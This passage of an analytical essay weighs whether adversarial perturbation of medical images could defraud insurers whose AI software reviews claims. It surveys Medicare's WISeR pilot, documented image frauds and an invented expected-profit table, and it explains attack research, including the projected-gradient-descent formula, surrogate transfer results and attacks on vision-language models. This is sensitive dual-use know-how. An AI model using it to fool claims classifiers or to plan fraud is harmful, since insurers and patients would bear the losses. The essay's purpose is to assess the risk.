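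Humata Health reports more than 10,000 submissions between January 5 and April 1, 2026. It does not give the share that its software approved on its own, but it says that for the most common types of case, the AI approved 88 percent of "cases that should've affirmed". This probably means that the software recognized 88 percent of the requests that deserved approval and sent the other 12 percent to a person. Like NovoDynamics' 86 percent, this figure does not measure how often the software approved requests it should have refused.

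Other accounts of WISeR give people a larger role. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that vendors say humans make the final decisions on approvals, which contradicts Humata's slides. An unnamed engineer in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* says that CMS employees make the final decisions to approve or deny, and that the technology plays little or no part.

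The engineer's account is hard to reconcile with the official rules. In its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), CMS tells the companies to issue the decisions themselves. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the companies, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The disagreement over approvals may reflect differences between the six companies. Humata's slides are specific and describe its own workflow, so they are good evidence for Oklahoma but not necessarily for the other five states.

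About a month before the pilot launched, Innovaccer, the company in charge in Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve all requests until it was. This is in records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS to obtain. The records do not establish whether Innovaccer did so, or for how long. If it did, a provider who knew about the plan could have had a request approved without manipulating anything.

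Elsewhere, two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. In Texas, about 62 percent of requests were approved on first submission and 84 percent after physician review, according to figures in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures describe the same requests, physician review led to approval for more than half of those not approved at first.

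A study described in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received steroid injections for back pain 15 percent less often than expected, and use of the other services studied was nearly 20 percent lower. The gap was widest in the first three months. It then narrowed, perhaps because the companies cleared their backlogs or because doctors learned what to write in a request. The study cannot show which explanation is right or whether the missing care was wasteful.

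Neither these documents nor the Medicare policies on moles and eyelids make payment depend on an algorithm's reading of an image. Medicare pays clinics to have software read retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, but the fee is the same whatever the software finds. Private insurers publish much less than Medicare does about how they review claims, so they may have internal systems closer to the dental model.

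### Why approvals get less scrutiny than denials

In both the dental and the WISeR systems, software can let a claim through more easily than it can stop one. Under WISeR's rules, CMS requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal, and says that the aim is to "drive towards 'auto-approvals'" wherever possible. The WISeR Participant Guide tells companies to use both technology and clinicians to process requests, but explicitly requires medical review only for refusals on coverage grounds. Humata's product works in a similar way. *AI Prior Authorization* (Pennic, 2025) reports that the AI "can only approve requests" and passes everything else to a clinician.

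CMS says that federal law requires a health professional to review denials, according to Federal Budget IQ's *WISeR Medicare decision technology kicks off*. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. It reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed physicians and other qualified professionals. A strict reading could rule out automatic approvals too, although the law was mainly meant to stop automated denials. In 2025, Arizona, Maryland and Texas also passed laws restricting automated denials. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, so they leave out many Americans with private coverage.

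Lawmakers had good reason to focus on denials. A wrongful denial can leave a patient in pain or without treatment, while a wrongful approval usually costs the payer money, and payers can protect their own finances. Automatic approval also spares honest doctors and patients a wait. But rules focused on denials don't stop a provider from committing fraud with a claim that the software approves.

If software could approve claims from photographs and only refusals went to a specialist, the specialist would see a perturbed photograph only if it had failed to fool the software. The specialist might catch a clumsy cheat this way, but would never see the photographs that succeeded unless someone audited the approvals. This weakens the skeptics' objection that a specialist would notice a perturbed photograph.

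The same rules also make it harder for an insurer to cheat. In a scenario described by Finlayson and colleagues, an insurer avoids paying for eye operations by adding noise to retinal photographs, which leads to a refusal. Under a rule like WISeR's, that refusal would go to a clinician, who could look at the photograph and see the disease. This protection depends on how well the clinician reviews the case. EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them, and Humata Health aims to cut clinicians' review time by more than half, with a summary that directs them to the criteria the request did not meet.

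Before AI, payers seldom looked at the evidence behind a claim. The dental software screens claims that would mostly have escaped a spot check, and WISeR added a check in six states where doctors had rarely needed permission for these services. Both systems have therefore made it harder to get an unsupported claim paid. A payer would create a new weakness if it used software to replace people who had been reading the evidence, as India's scheme has begun to do for documents.

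The WISeR companies also have a financial reason to be careful with approvals. They receive a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, so they earn nothing from approving a fraudulent request. CMS audits their decisions and reduces their pay for poor quality, though EFF found that low scores cut payment rates by only 5 to 10 percent. But the companies also pay for reviews, and an automatic approval costs them much less than a case that needs a nurse and a medical director. A company might therefore do best by sending expensive or suspicious requests to people and approving routine ones automatically.

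Under what CMS calls gold carding, providers whose requests usually succeed may soon become exempt from WISeR's checks for a set period, after which CMS expects a reassessment. Humata Health gives the threshold as a 90 percent approval rate and the starting date as July 2026. The exemption is a sensible way to spare honest doctors paperwork, but it also gives a dishonest provider an easier option than manipulating evidence, which is to submit sound requests until the exemption begins and unsound claims afterward. The reassessment would limit how long this could go on, provided someone checked the records behind the exempt claims.

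### How far Finlayson's concession still holds

For dental insurance, Finlayson's 2019 statement is out of date. Software now reads X-rays for payers, and its output affects which claims a clinician sees before payment. The evidence for this is good, because an insurer's own chief science officer has discussed the system publicly. The evidence that software gives final approval without human involvement is weaker and comes mostly from companies that sell the software. Still, a claim that the software does not flag and nobody spot-checks will be paid. The first two of the six conditions for the mole scenario therefore probably hold for some dental claims: a model reads the image, and its output leads to payment without an effective human check.

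The concession still seems largely right for American medical insurance. AI has spread quickly through prior authorization, and at least one Medicare contractor lets it approve requests alone, but the known systems work from text. India's scheme is similar for now, but it already automates payment on a large scale and has asked developers for software that reads scans, so it could change faster than American medicine. WISeR may not last long enough to adopt such software. The law that funds it expires on December 11, 2026, and Hanson reports that a House committee has already approved a bill that would bar federal money for it.

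Dentistry is less lucrative than the settings Finlayson and colleagues had in mind. A deep cleaning typically brings in a few hundred dollars for each quarter of the mouth, so a dishonest dentist would need many patients to make much money. Dermatology, the original example, has changed less. Medicare still does not use a classifier to check claims for moles, so a dishonest dermatologist would have none to fool.

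## How image fraud is actually committed and what manipulation would add

Insurers paid out on false images long before any insurer used software to read images. Court and press records can therefore help check Matthew Lungren's remark that there are easier ways to defraud the system. These records cover only people who were caught, so they would leave out any method that went unnoticed. But they show what people with a financial motive and ready access to medical images chose to do.

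### Copied scans in Wuxi

The clearest case of image substitution comes from Wuxi Hongqiao Hospital, a private hospital in eastern China. In October 2024, the agency that runs China's public medical insurance accused it of illegally using nearly 22.3 million yuan ($3.16 million) of insurance money (Wang, 2024, *Wuxi hospital accused of rampant fraud*). About half of that allegedly came from fabricated medical records.

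The agency found that the hospital offered free checkups and persuaded insured people to pose as inpatients. A doctor wrote false records of a hospital stay to fit each person's actual health. An ultrasound technician then searched the hospital's database for a real patient's images that matched the records and copied them. Each false stay brought in 5,000 to 8,000 yuan, or about $700 to $1,100, which the participants shared. At that rate, half of the 22.3 million yuan would represent roughly 1,400 to 2,200 stays.

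Copying scans must have taken the hospital almost no effort. Its archive was full of scans showing genuine illnesses. Any person or program that examined a copy would find a real abnormality, so a technician with access to such an archive does not need to perturb an image.

Inconsistencies in the records gave the scheme away, rather than the images. *15 people under criminal coercive measures for falsifying medical records* (Global Times, 2024) reports that Zhu Chenggang, a radiologist at the hospital, noticed diagnoses based on scans that his department had never performed. These records had no image number, so the staff had apparently not even copied an image for some patients. The system also showed patients having a second MRI within a minute of the first, although Zhu said the machine needed at least 10 to 15 minutes to scan a lower spine.

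Zhu's account reached the media in September 2024. Within days, police had detained 15 people and the hospital had closed (Wang, 2024, *15 detained after healthcare fraud scheme*). By October, the number of detainees had risen to 24. The published findings include the sums but not the date the scheme began, so it is hard to say how long the copied images went unnoticed.

A smaller Chinese case took even less effort. Investigators in Jiangxi province found that a township clinic had ordered 34 chest X-rays in about five months for two elderly residents of a care home, one admitted with a slipped disk and the other with inflamed gums. The clinic was caught because neither condition justified that many chest X-rays. The machine had no record of 16 of them. The doctor first said the patients' illnesses required the X-rays, then admitted that the clinic routinely invented treatments and hospital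 stays to raise its income. *虚报检查套医保* (2023), an article on the website of China's anti-corruption agency, describes the case and puts the clinic's total violations at 122,700 yuan.

Such cases are common enough that Wuxi should not be treated as an isolated one. Chinese courts decided 1,156 criminal cases of medical insurance fraud in 2024, nearly as many as in the previous three years combined, according to Arnold & Porter's *Chinese Regulators Continue Enforcement Actions Against Medical Insurance Fraud* (2025). That count covers every kind of medical insurance fraud, and most of the cases may not have involved images.

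### Broken teeth in Wisconsin

Scott Charmoli, a dentist in Jackson, Wisconsin, submitted genuine images of the right patient and the right tooth. Beginning in 2015, he pressed patients to accept crowns, which cover damaged teeth. He then broke the tooth with his drill, photographed and X-rayed the damage, and sent the images to the insurer. Insurers assumed the images showed the tooth before treatment and paid, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Wisconsin, in *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (2022). When an insurer denied a claim, he followed up with false statements.

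Charmoli billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019. He fitted over 1,000 in 2016 and over 700 in each of the next three years, which suggests a price of around $1,300 each. The $4.2 million overstates the fraud, because some of his patients presumably did need crowns. An insurance executive testified that Wisconsin dentists typically fit fewer than six crowns per 100 patients, while Charmoli fitted more than 32 per 100 in 2019, according to Becker's Dental's *Wisconsin dentist found guilty of intentionally damaging patients' teeth*. If his patients needed crowns at the usual rate, more than four in five of the crowns he fitted that year were unnecessary.

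Charmoli's scheme lasted more than four years. One insurer's data placed him at or above the 95th percentile for crowns in every year from 2016 to 2019, yet the buyer of his practice, Pako Major, exposed him. Major bought the practice in January 2019, and Charmoli kept treating patients there until August. After Charmoli left, Major reviewed the files and thought the number of crowns looked wrong, as DrBicuspid reported in *Dentist accused of breaking teeth in $4M fraud scheme* (2022).

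In March 2022, a jury convicted Charmoli of five counts of health care fraud and two of making false statements. According to *Grafton Dentist Sentenced to 54 months' imprisonment* (2022), from the same federal prosecutors, he also had to forfeit $1.04 million, and restitution to patients and insurers was still to come. The judge called the fraud unusual because Charmoli had physically injured his own patients.

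Breaking patients' teeth to bill for crowns was a horrible but effective way to commit fraud. A dentist has to grind a tooth down to fit a crown anyway, so breaking it first adds little work. The resulting X-ray contains no trace of editing and matches the patient's other teeth. A classifier would have correctly reported a broken tooth, and a human reviewer would have agreed. The dentist lied about when the damage happened, and no improvement to the classifier would have uncovered that.

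### Real X-rays with false dates, and no X-rays at all

Other people have left the image unaltered and lied about it in the bill. Thomas O'Lear ran an Ohio company that took portable X-rays in nursing homes. Between 2013 and 2017 he billed public programs $3.7 million for services his company had not provided and received $2 million, according to AuntMinnie's *President of Ohio portable x-ray firm gets 15-year prison term*. Some of the X-rays were real, but the company would take several in one visit and bill them as if they came from different days, or take one view and bill for more.

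Other examinations never took place, including about 151 that O'Lear dated after the patients had died. When a Medicaid insurer audited him, he needed evidence quickly. He forged order forms, signatures and radiology reports, and used the same X-ray repeatedly, both as different images of one patient and as images of different patients. He had an X-ray business but did not take new images of a volunteer. A jury convicted him in April 2022, and he received 15 years in prison.

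O'Lear was a company president, not a physician. The nearest case of a physician misreporting genuine images is Michael Rosin, a Florida dermatologist convicted over false cancer diagnoses he made from his own slides. Like Charmoli and the hospital in Wuxi, Rosin was exposed by someone who could see how the practice worked, in his case his office manager.

Many frauds can be committed without an image. A Los Angeles dentist received 40 months in prison for his part in a $3.8 million scheme that billed insurers for crowns and fillings that patients never got, according to HHS OIG's *Los Angeles Dentist Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison* (2019). NADP's *Addressing Fraud and Abuse in Dentistry* (2026) describes two Texas dentists and their management companies, who paid $3.1 million to settle allegations over children's fillings that nobody performed, and an Alaska dentist who sedated nearly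 all his patients because Medicaid paid for the anesthesia. NADP, an association of dental plans, puts dental fraud at between $5.2 billion and $17.4 billion a year. That range is too wide to be very useful, and dental plans have an interest in a high figure.

### Edited X-rays

Documented cases of retouching are rarer. Michael Davis, a dentist and expert witness, describes one from New Mexico in Dentistry Today. William Gardner, another dentist, allegedly sent the insurer Delta Dental two X-rays of the same tooth to support claims for a crown. The second seemed to be a photocopy of the first with decay added. The angle was exactly the same, which would be nearly impossible in two separate exposures, and the outline of the first film's clipped corners was visible on the copy.

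In January 2021 a federal judge refused to block the revocation of Gardner's license. Davis treats the alteration as proven, but the passage he quotes about it comes from a complaint, and the ruling he describes concerned the license. If the allegation is true, Gardner made the two X-rays easy to compare by sending the original as well. An insurer that received only the second X-ray would have had much less evidence of alteration.

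In a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Dental Association*, Tsang, Sweet and Wood altered dental X-rays to show decay, fractures, large fillings and disease around the roots, then asked insurance companies to authorize treatment. The companies agreed "in each case", according to a passage quoted in Dentistry Today.

People still cite this result, usually without its sample size. Dentistry Today, DrBicuspid's *Study* and *Detecting the manipulation of digital clinical records in dental practice* (Díaz-Flores García, Labajo González and colleagues, 2017) all omit the number of requests. That number matters because insurers who normally approved only 55 percent of requests would still approve all of them about one time in twenty if there were just five. With 20 requests, the normal approval rate would have to be about 86 percent for unanimous approval to be that likely. These accounts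 also mention no comparison with unaltered X-rays, so the insurers may have approved nearly everything they received.

DrBicuspid reports that the insurers approved compensation, but the quoted passage is about authorization before treatment, which "could have led to payment". The study is decent evidence that a retouched X-ray could get past an insurer in the 1990s, but it does not show how often this would work or whether it would work now.

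Later tests also suggest that people are bad at spotting retouched X-rays. Díaz-Flores García and colleagues sent 66 dentists ten pairs of images, each with an original and a version altered in Photoshop. The dentists had unlimited time and only had to say which was which. They were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and none got all ten pairs right.

*Fraudulent Use of Radiographic Images* (Bóscolo, Almeida and colleagues, 2002) tested whether 70 dentists could find alterations in radiographs without seeing the originals. Radiologists made 15 changes across nine images, such as adding an implant or raising the level of the bone, and left a tenth image alone. The average dentist gave two correct answers and reported about 12 changes that did not exist. An insurer that relied on its dentists' suspicions would therefore accuse many honest people. A dentist's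 own edits might be easier to spot than the radiologists' were, but a claims reviewer also has less time and usually no reason to look for them.

Retouching may be more common than the court records suggest. The dental software company Pearl told Dentistry Today that one provider had used the same X-ray of a toothless mouth to get dentures approved for almost 40 patients, and that another had submitted one patient's full set of X-rays 18 times. But Pearl's program searched for identical images and was not designed to find altered ones, so these cases don't show that copying is more common than retouching.

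Allan Farman, a dental radiology professor, told DrBicuspid that tampering was nothing new, because a darkroom technician could always make film appear to show disease. Software has made tampering quicker and easier, but that alone would not give a dishonest dentist a reason to learn about perturbations.

### AI-generated images and records

A fraudster can now also ask an image generator for an X-ray. Most press coverage of this risk in 2026 goes back to a study in *Radiology* by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues. RSNA, the journal's publisher, describes the study in its release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them real. ChatGPT made fake X-rays of various parts of the body, and RoentGen, an open-source program from Stanford, made fake chest X-rays.

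The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41 percent, which would be seven of the 17, raised the possibility of AI-generated images. Once they knew that there were fakes, they told real from fake correctly 75 percent of the time on average. The 41 percent is the share who suspected AI images without being warned, not an accuracy score. It is the more relevant figure for insurance because a claims reviewer normally has no warning.

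Individual accuracy on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58 to 92 percent, and years of experience made no difference. Four AI models given the same task scored between 57 and 85 percent. Tordjman said that the fakes often look "too perfect", with overly smooth bones and unusually clean fractures. The researchers acknowledged that newer versions of the generator could remove these signs, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

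The study gives good evidence that a generated X-ray can look real, but the bone in it may not match the claimant's earlier X-rays. Tordjman's example was a fraudulent lawsuit over a made-up fracture, where the defendant would have good reason to ask for another X-ray. The radiologists judged only whether images were authentic, so the study did not test whether an insurer would pay a claim based on a fake one.

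Warnings from the insurance industry far outnumber cases. Recamara (2026), in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*, quotes an investigator at the insurer Highmark who says the industry is "starting to see" AI used against it. Recamara also notes that a language model can document a procedure that never took place, and lists fake medical records and synthetic patients among the dangers. Cawley (2026), in *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud*, reports a similar warning about insurance as a whole.

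The actual charges that Recamara describes involve audio recordings. In June 2025 federal prosecutors charged two executives of Pakistani marketing companies with using AI to fake recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products. The recordings allegedly supported about $703 million in fraudulent claims. *Criminals scamming billions from Medicare using fake AI voices, hacking data* (2026), a republished *New York Post* investigation, reports another allegation by federal authorities, that a group based in the Philippines trained AI voices to sound like elderly Americans and answer insurers' calls about suspicious claims.

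Those two allegations are specific, and both involve getting past a check that relied on a person's voice. The industry's totals are much less useful. Recamara cites estimates from two anti-fraud organizations, one of up to $480 billion a year lost to health care fraud and the other of about $105 billion, but neither separates out the losses that involve AI. A security company did report a count, with some customers seeing 15,000 bot calls in a couple of months, but those calls may or may not have led to false claims.

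None of these sources describes an insurer paying a claim based on an AI-generated scan. Such cases may well exist, since the tools are cheap and radiologists fail to detect many of the fakes. Fake text is probably the more immediate problem in American medical insurance, where the software that approves requests mostly processes documents.

### Whether anyone has used a perturbation

No documented health insurance claim appears to have used a computed perturbation. The people in these cases copied, retouched, reused or misdated images, or broke a tooth and photographed it. Every method would have worked on a human reviewer, and most required no skill beyond what the person already used at work.

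The absence of known cases of perturbed images in insurance claims is weaker evidence against their use than it seems. Hardly any payer ran images through a classifier until recently, and an insurer would have to look for a well-made perturbation to detect it.

On the other hand, almost none of these frauds were discovered through the images. A radiologist saw impossible scan times, an office manager reported her employer, a buyer counted crowns, and investigators became suspicious of a run of chest X-rays. A dentist who perturbed hundreds of X-rays could be caught in the same ways, and investigators would then probably find the software. If many providers had been doing this for years, at least one case should have surfaced by now. But it is too early to expect one involving dental insurers that adopted image-reading software only in the past few years.

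### When perturbation would pay best

A fraudster who thinks about money alone would choose the method with the highest expected profit:

expected profit = chance of payment × payment − cost − chance of discovery × penalty

Suppose a dentist wants an insurer to pay $1,000 for treating a healthy tooth. Discovery would cost the dentist $20,000 in fines, repayments and lost work. Copying an X-ray from another patient costs $5 of staff time, and the claim then has a 90 percent chance of being paid and a 1 percent chance of being discovered. The expected profit is $900 − $5 − $200, or $695.

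The table applies the same calculation to the other methods. All the numbers are invented. Each cell gives the chance of payment, the chance of discovery and the resulting profit. Staging, Charmoli's method, costs more because the dentist then has to repair the tooth, and it is riskier because patients may complain.

| Method | Cost | A person reviews every image | Software reviews images; insurer checks that they show the right patient | Software reviews images; insurer also checks for editing and generation |
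|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | $5 | 90%, 1%: $695 | 30%, 5%: −$705 | 30%, 5%: −$705 |
| Editing | $20 | 85%, 1%: $630 | 85%, 1%: $630 | 30%, 5%: −$720 |
| Generating | $10 | 80%, 1%: $590 | 40%, 4%: −$410 | 30%, 5%: −$710 |
| Staging | $300 | 95%, 2%: $250 | 95%, 2%: $250 | 95%, 2%: $250 |
| Perturbing | $50 | 10%, 1%: −$150 | 70%, 1%: $450 | 70%, 1%: $450 |

Perturbation loses $150 when a person reviews the images and makes $450 when software does. Switching to software adds little to the profit from the other methods, because they fool people too. Perturbation is therefore worth considering only when a model reviews the images. Even then, copying is more profitable, at $695, until the insurer starts checking whose X-ray it has received.

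Finlayson and colleagues predicted that these identity checks would push cheats from substituting images to perturbing them. Based on the middle column, this prediction seems to skip a step, because a retouched X-ray of the right patient also passes an identity check. With these numbers, perturbation would have to succeed more than 88 percent of the time to beat editing. The dentist has good reason to switch to perturbation only if the insurer's checks also catch edited images but miss perturbed ones.

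In the last column, perturbation is the most profitable method, and it beats staging as long as its chance of payment is above 50 percent. Most dentists, including most dishonest ones, would presumably refuse to break a patient's tooth. Their only alternative in the table is to stop cheating with images, and perturbation would be profitable for them at any chance of payment above 25 percent. So the escalation argument can work, but only if the insurer is very good at checking where images come from and whether anyone has altered them, yet relies on a program alone to interpret them. If that insurer has a person look at each image before paying, the profit from perturbation falls back to −$150.

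The $50 cost assumes that the dentist spends $20,000 on software and uses it for 400 claims. With only 40 claims, the cost would be $500 each and the profit would disappear. AI coding tools could make the software almost free, but in the last column that would only lower the success rate needed to beat staging from 50 to 45 percent. A harsher penalty could matter more. A dentist would find it hard to justify perturbation software to a jury, and if discovery cost that dentist $40,000, the expected profit would fall to $250, the same as for staging.

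The formula treats each claim separately, which makes all five methods look better than they are. In practice, the chance of discovery rises with the number of claims, as it did for Charmoli, and perturbing an image does not hide an abnormal volume such as 1,000 crowns a year.

It also leaves out frauds that need no image. Say the dentist bills $200 for a filling that nobody performed, with a 95 percent chance of payment, no cost and a 0.25 percent chance of discovery. The expected profit is $140, so four invented fillings earn an expected $560, more than one perturbed X-ray. A dentist could do both, but if the dentist can submit only so many false claims before somebody notices, the two methods compete. Lungren's easier ways will then often be more profitable, unless the treatments that require images pay much better.

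The most important guess in the table is the 70 percent chance that a claim with a perturbed image gets paid. It assumes that the dentist can reliably fool the insurer's program, which the dentist has never been able to examine.

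## Whether an attack would work on a claims system the attacker cannot see

With the invented figures above, a dentist who perturbs X-rays makes money only if the insurer pays more than a quarter of the altered claims. Nobody seems to have published that rate for a real insurer. Researchers have instead measured how often a perturbed image fools a classifier they built or downloaded themselves. The attacks succeed almost always in some tests and hardly ever in others, depending heavily on how similar the attacker's own model is to the target.

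### The 2018 experiments

Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers that each answered one yes-or-no question. One looked for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in magnified photographs of moles. All three used ResNet-50, a common design for image recognition. Each was pre-trained to sort everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, before the team trained it further on public medical images.

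The attack, projected gradient descent, repeats one small calculation. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, use the same method and write each round more or less like this:

xₜ₊₁ = clip[ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ; θ), y) ) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t rounds, f is the classifier, θ stands for its internal numbers, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓL, has an entry for each pixel showing how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the same step, α. Clip pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the limit ε from its original value.

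Bortsova and colleagues changed each pixel in steps of 0.01, up to a total of 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1. A pixel that starts at 0.500 can rise to 0.510 and then to 0.520, but no higher.

An outsider has to use a surrogate's f and θ in place of the insurer's.

This table shows how many images the 2018 classifiers labeled correctly. A lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
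|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Perturbed, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Natural patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The black-box perturbations worked almost perfectly on retinal images but much less well on images of moles. The classifier mislabeled 12.4 percent of the unaltered mole images. Assuming it still mislabeled those after the attack, the attack reversed about 57 percent of its correct answers. The same calculation gives 84 percent for chest X-rays.

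An insurer would have gained little by acting only on high-confidence predictions. The classifiers' average confidence in their predictions was 91 to 93 percent on images altered by black-box perturbation, compared with 90 to 96 percent on unaltered images.

On moles and X-rays, computed patches transferred even better than perturbations, though the patches are plainly visible. The natural patch, a control cut from a real image, shows that covering part of the picture explains only some of the drop in accuracy, although on moles even this crude method lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points.

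These results proved that the attack was possible, but they probably overstate an outsider's chances of success. The "black-box" surrogate had the same architecture as the target and, according to Bortsova and colleagues, was trained on the same data. A dermatologist would know far less about an insurer's software. The figures also include errors in both directions, while the dermatologist only wants to turn "benign" into "malignant".

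### When the attacker knows less

Finlayson and colleagues had reasons to expect that an outsider could make a good guess at a model's design. Nearly all the most successful published medical classifiers of the time started from one of a few ImageNet networks, and they thought developers would probably disclose their designs for transparency.

Bortsova and colleagues tested how a wrong guess about the target affects an attack. They used two designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and split each collection of images in half by patient, so that the surrogate and the target could be trained on different people. The attacker could not send the target any test images. They reported the results as AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. An attack can push the score below 0.5 by making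 the classifier rate healthy images above diseased ones more often than not.

| What the surrogate had in common with the target | Retina | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Same design, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Same design, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Different design, different patients | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Different design, different patients, half as many images | 0.80 | 0.69 |

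An attacker in the position described in the last row barely affects the retinal classifier. Even that result may overstate the attacker's success, because both halves of the data came from the same public collection, while an insurer's images would come from other clinics and cameras.

However, none of the models in the table were pre-trained, and pre-training greatly changed the results for retinal images. When target and surrogate were both pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on the same images, the target's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00 if they had the same design and to 0.24 if they didn't. When only the target was pre-trained and the designs differed, the AUC fell only to 0.86. The pattern was similar but weaker for chest X-rays. For slides of lymph node tissue, pre-training both models made attacks somewhat less effective.

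This is a problem for insurers, because anyone can download a network trained on ImageNet. Giving up pre-training can also make a classifier perform much worse. Bortsova and colleagues trained some targets on only a tenth of the development images. Attacks had little effect on the retinal classifier trained this way without pre-training, but its AUC was only 0.61 before any attack, too low for an insurer to use. With pre-training, its AUC was 0.88. Attacks built on a pre-trained surrogate that had learned from different patients cut that to 0.13 when the surrogate and target shared a design, and to 0.45 when their designs differed.

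Private training images may offer less protection than these experiments suggest. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked six chest X-ray classifiers of one design, each trained on a different collection. The classifier trained on a widely used National Institutes of Health collection gave the right top answer for 13.8 percent of the altered X-rays when the attacker used that classifier to alter them, and for just under 16 percent when the attacker used any of the other five. If the attack caused most of these errors, a surrogate trained on other hospitals' X-rays works almost as well as the target classifier itself. The results don't establish this, because they include no comparable figure for unaltered X-rays, and these classifiers choose among 18 findings, so many of the wrong answers may have had nothing to do with the attack.

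Research on everyday photographs gives another reason to distrust high transfer rates. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, compared how researchers had tested 18 attack methods. The surrogate and the target shared categories in every case and training images in nearly every case. Jalwana and colleagues instead trained surrogates on pictures collected from the internet. When these surrogates covered only two categories, the attacks lowered the targets' accuracy by an average of about 11 to 21 percent, depending on the version. It is more reasonable to assume shared categories in insurance, where the payer's coverage policy often reveals them. For example, a dermatologist can safely assume that software for mole claims separates benign from malignant.

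*When Background Matters* (2026) comes closer to the case of a payer that rents a general-purpose model. It attacked systems that take in medical images and answer in words. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model whose internals outsiders cannot see, its attack reached a success score of 0.408, compared with 0.274 for an earlier method. On InternVL, an open model, it reached 0.672. Models that reason step by step resisted the attack better. If a payer's system behaved like Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outsider's attack would probably fail more than half the time but still succeed often enough to worry the payer.

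*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures, but they are much less relevant. Most of its black-box attacks led to wrong answers on about 81 percent of images, and an attack that combined several surrogates reached 92 percent. The classifiers had been trained only on ImageNet and not on diagnosis, so they would presumably have been wrong about most images without an attack. The combined attack also used every model in the target's family, apparently including the target.

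### What a claims system adds

Bortsova and colleagues fed altered images directly into the classifier. A payer receives a file that may have been through an imaging program, a screenshot and an upload form, and its software must then shrink the image to the size the classifier expects. The chest X-ray models in those experiments used images of only 256 by 256 pixels. Shrinking and compression both discard fine detail, which is where a subtle perturbation tends to be.

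*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) measured how JPEG compression affects pictures of cats altered to pass as dogs. By the strict standard of keeping essentially all of their effect, only 19 percent of the pictures made with the paper's own method survived, and the figure for three older methods was between 1 and 15 percent. The typical picture made with the paper's method lost 15 points of confidence. Because that method stops as soon as the classifier is more than 50 percent sure of "dog", a loss of that size could easily bring the confidence back below 50 percent, unless the attacker had left a margin.

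Compression isn't a reliable defense for payers, though. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that light compression weakened attacks on software that spots AI-generated images but generally didn't stop them. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) found that compression can even help the attacker if the image is compressed before it is perturbed. In one test on small everyday images, a perturbation cut a classifier's accuracy to 23.4 percent on uncompressed images and to 8.5 percent on images that were already compressed. The provider controls everything that happens to the image before the upload, so only the processing that the payer does afterward can be expected to interfere with the attack.

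The payer also chooses the approval threshold. A perturbation that raises the estimated chance of melanoma from 10 to 60 percent succeeds if the payer approves at 50 percent but fails if it approves at 90. The 2018 attacks often produced very confident errors, so they might have cleared a high threshold, but they used a surrogate that closely matched the target model.

A claim may also include several images. If an insurer requires three X-rays that all show bone loss, and each perturbed X-ray has a 70 percent chance of fooling the software, all three would succeed 34 percent of the time, assuming the results are independent. They probably aren't, because all three depend on how closely the attacker's surrogate resembles the insurer's model, so the true figure would be between 34 and 70 percent.

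Codes and notes are a weaker obstacle, because the provider writes them and can make them agree with the altered picture. Software that looks for suspicious billing patterns may not help much either. In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) altered insurance records so that a fraud detector classed 99 percent of their fraudulent cases as legitimate. They did this without knowing the detector's training data or internal details. Evidence from other people, such as an earlier X-ray from a different dentist, is harder to fake.

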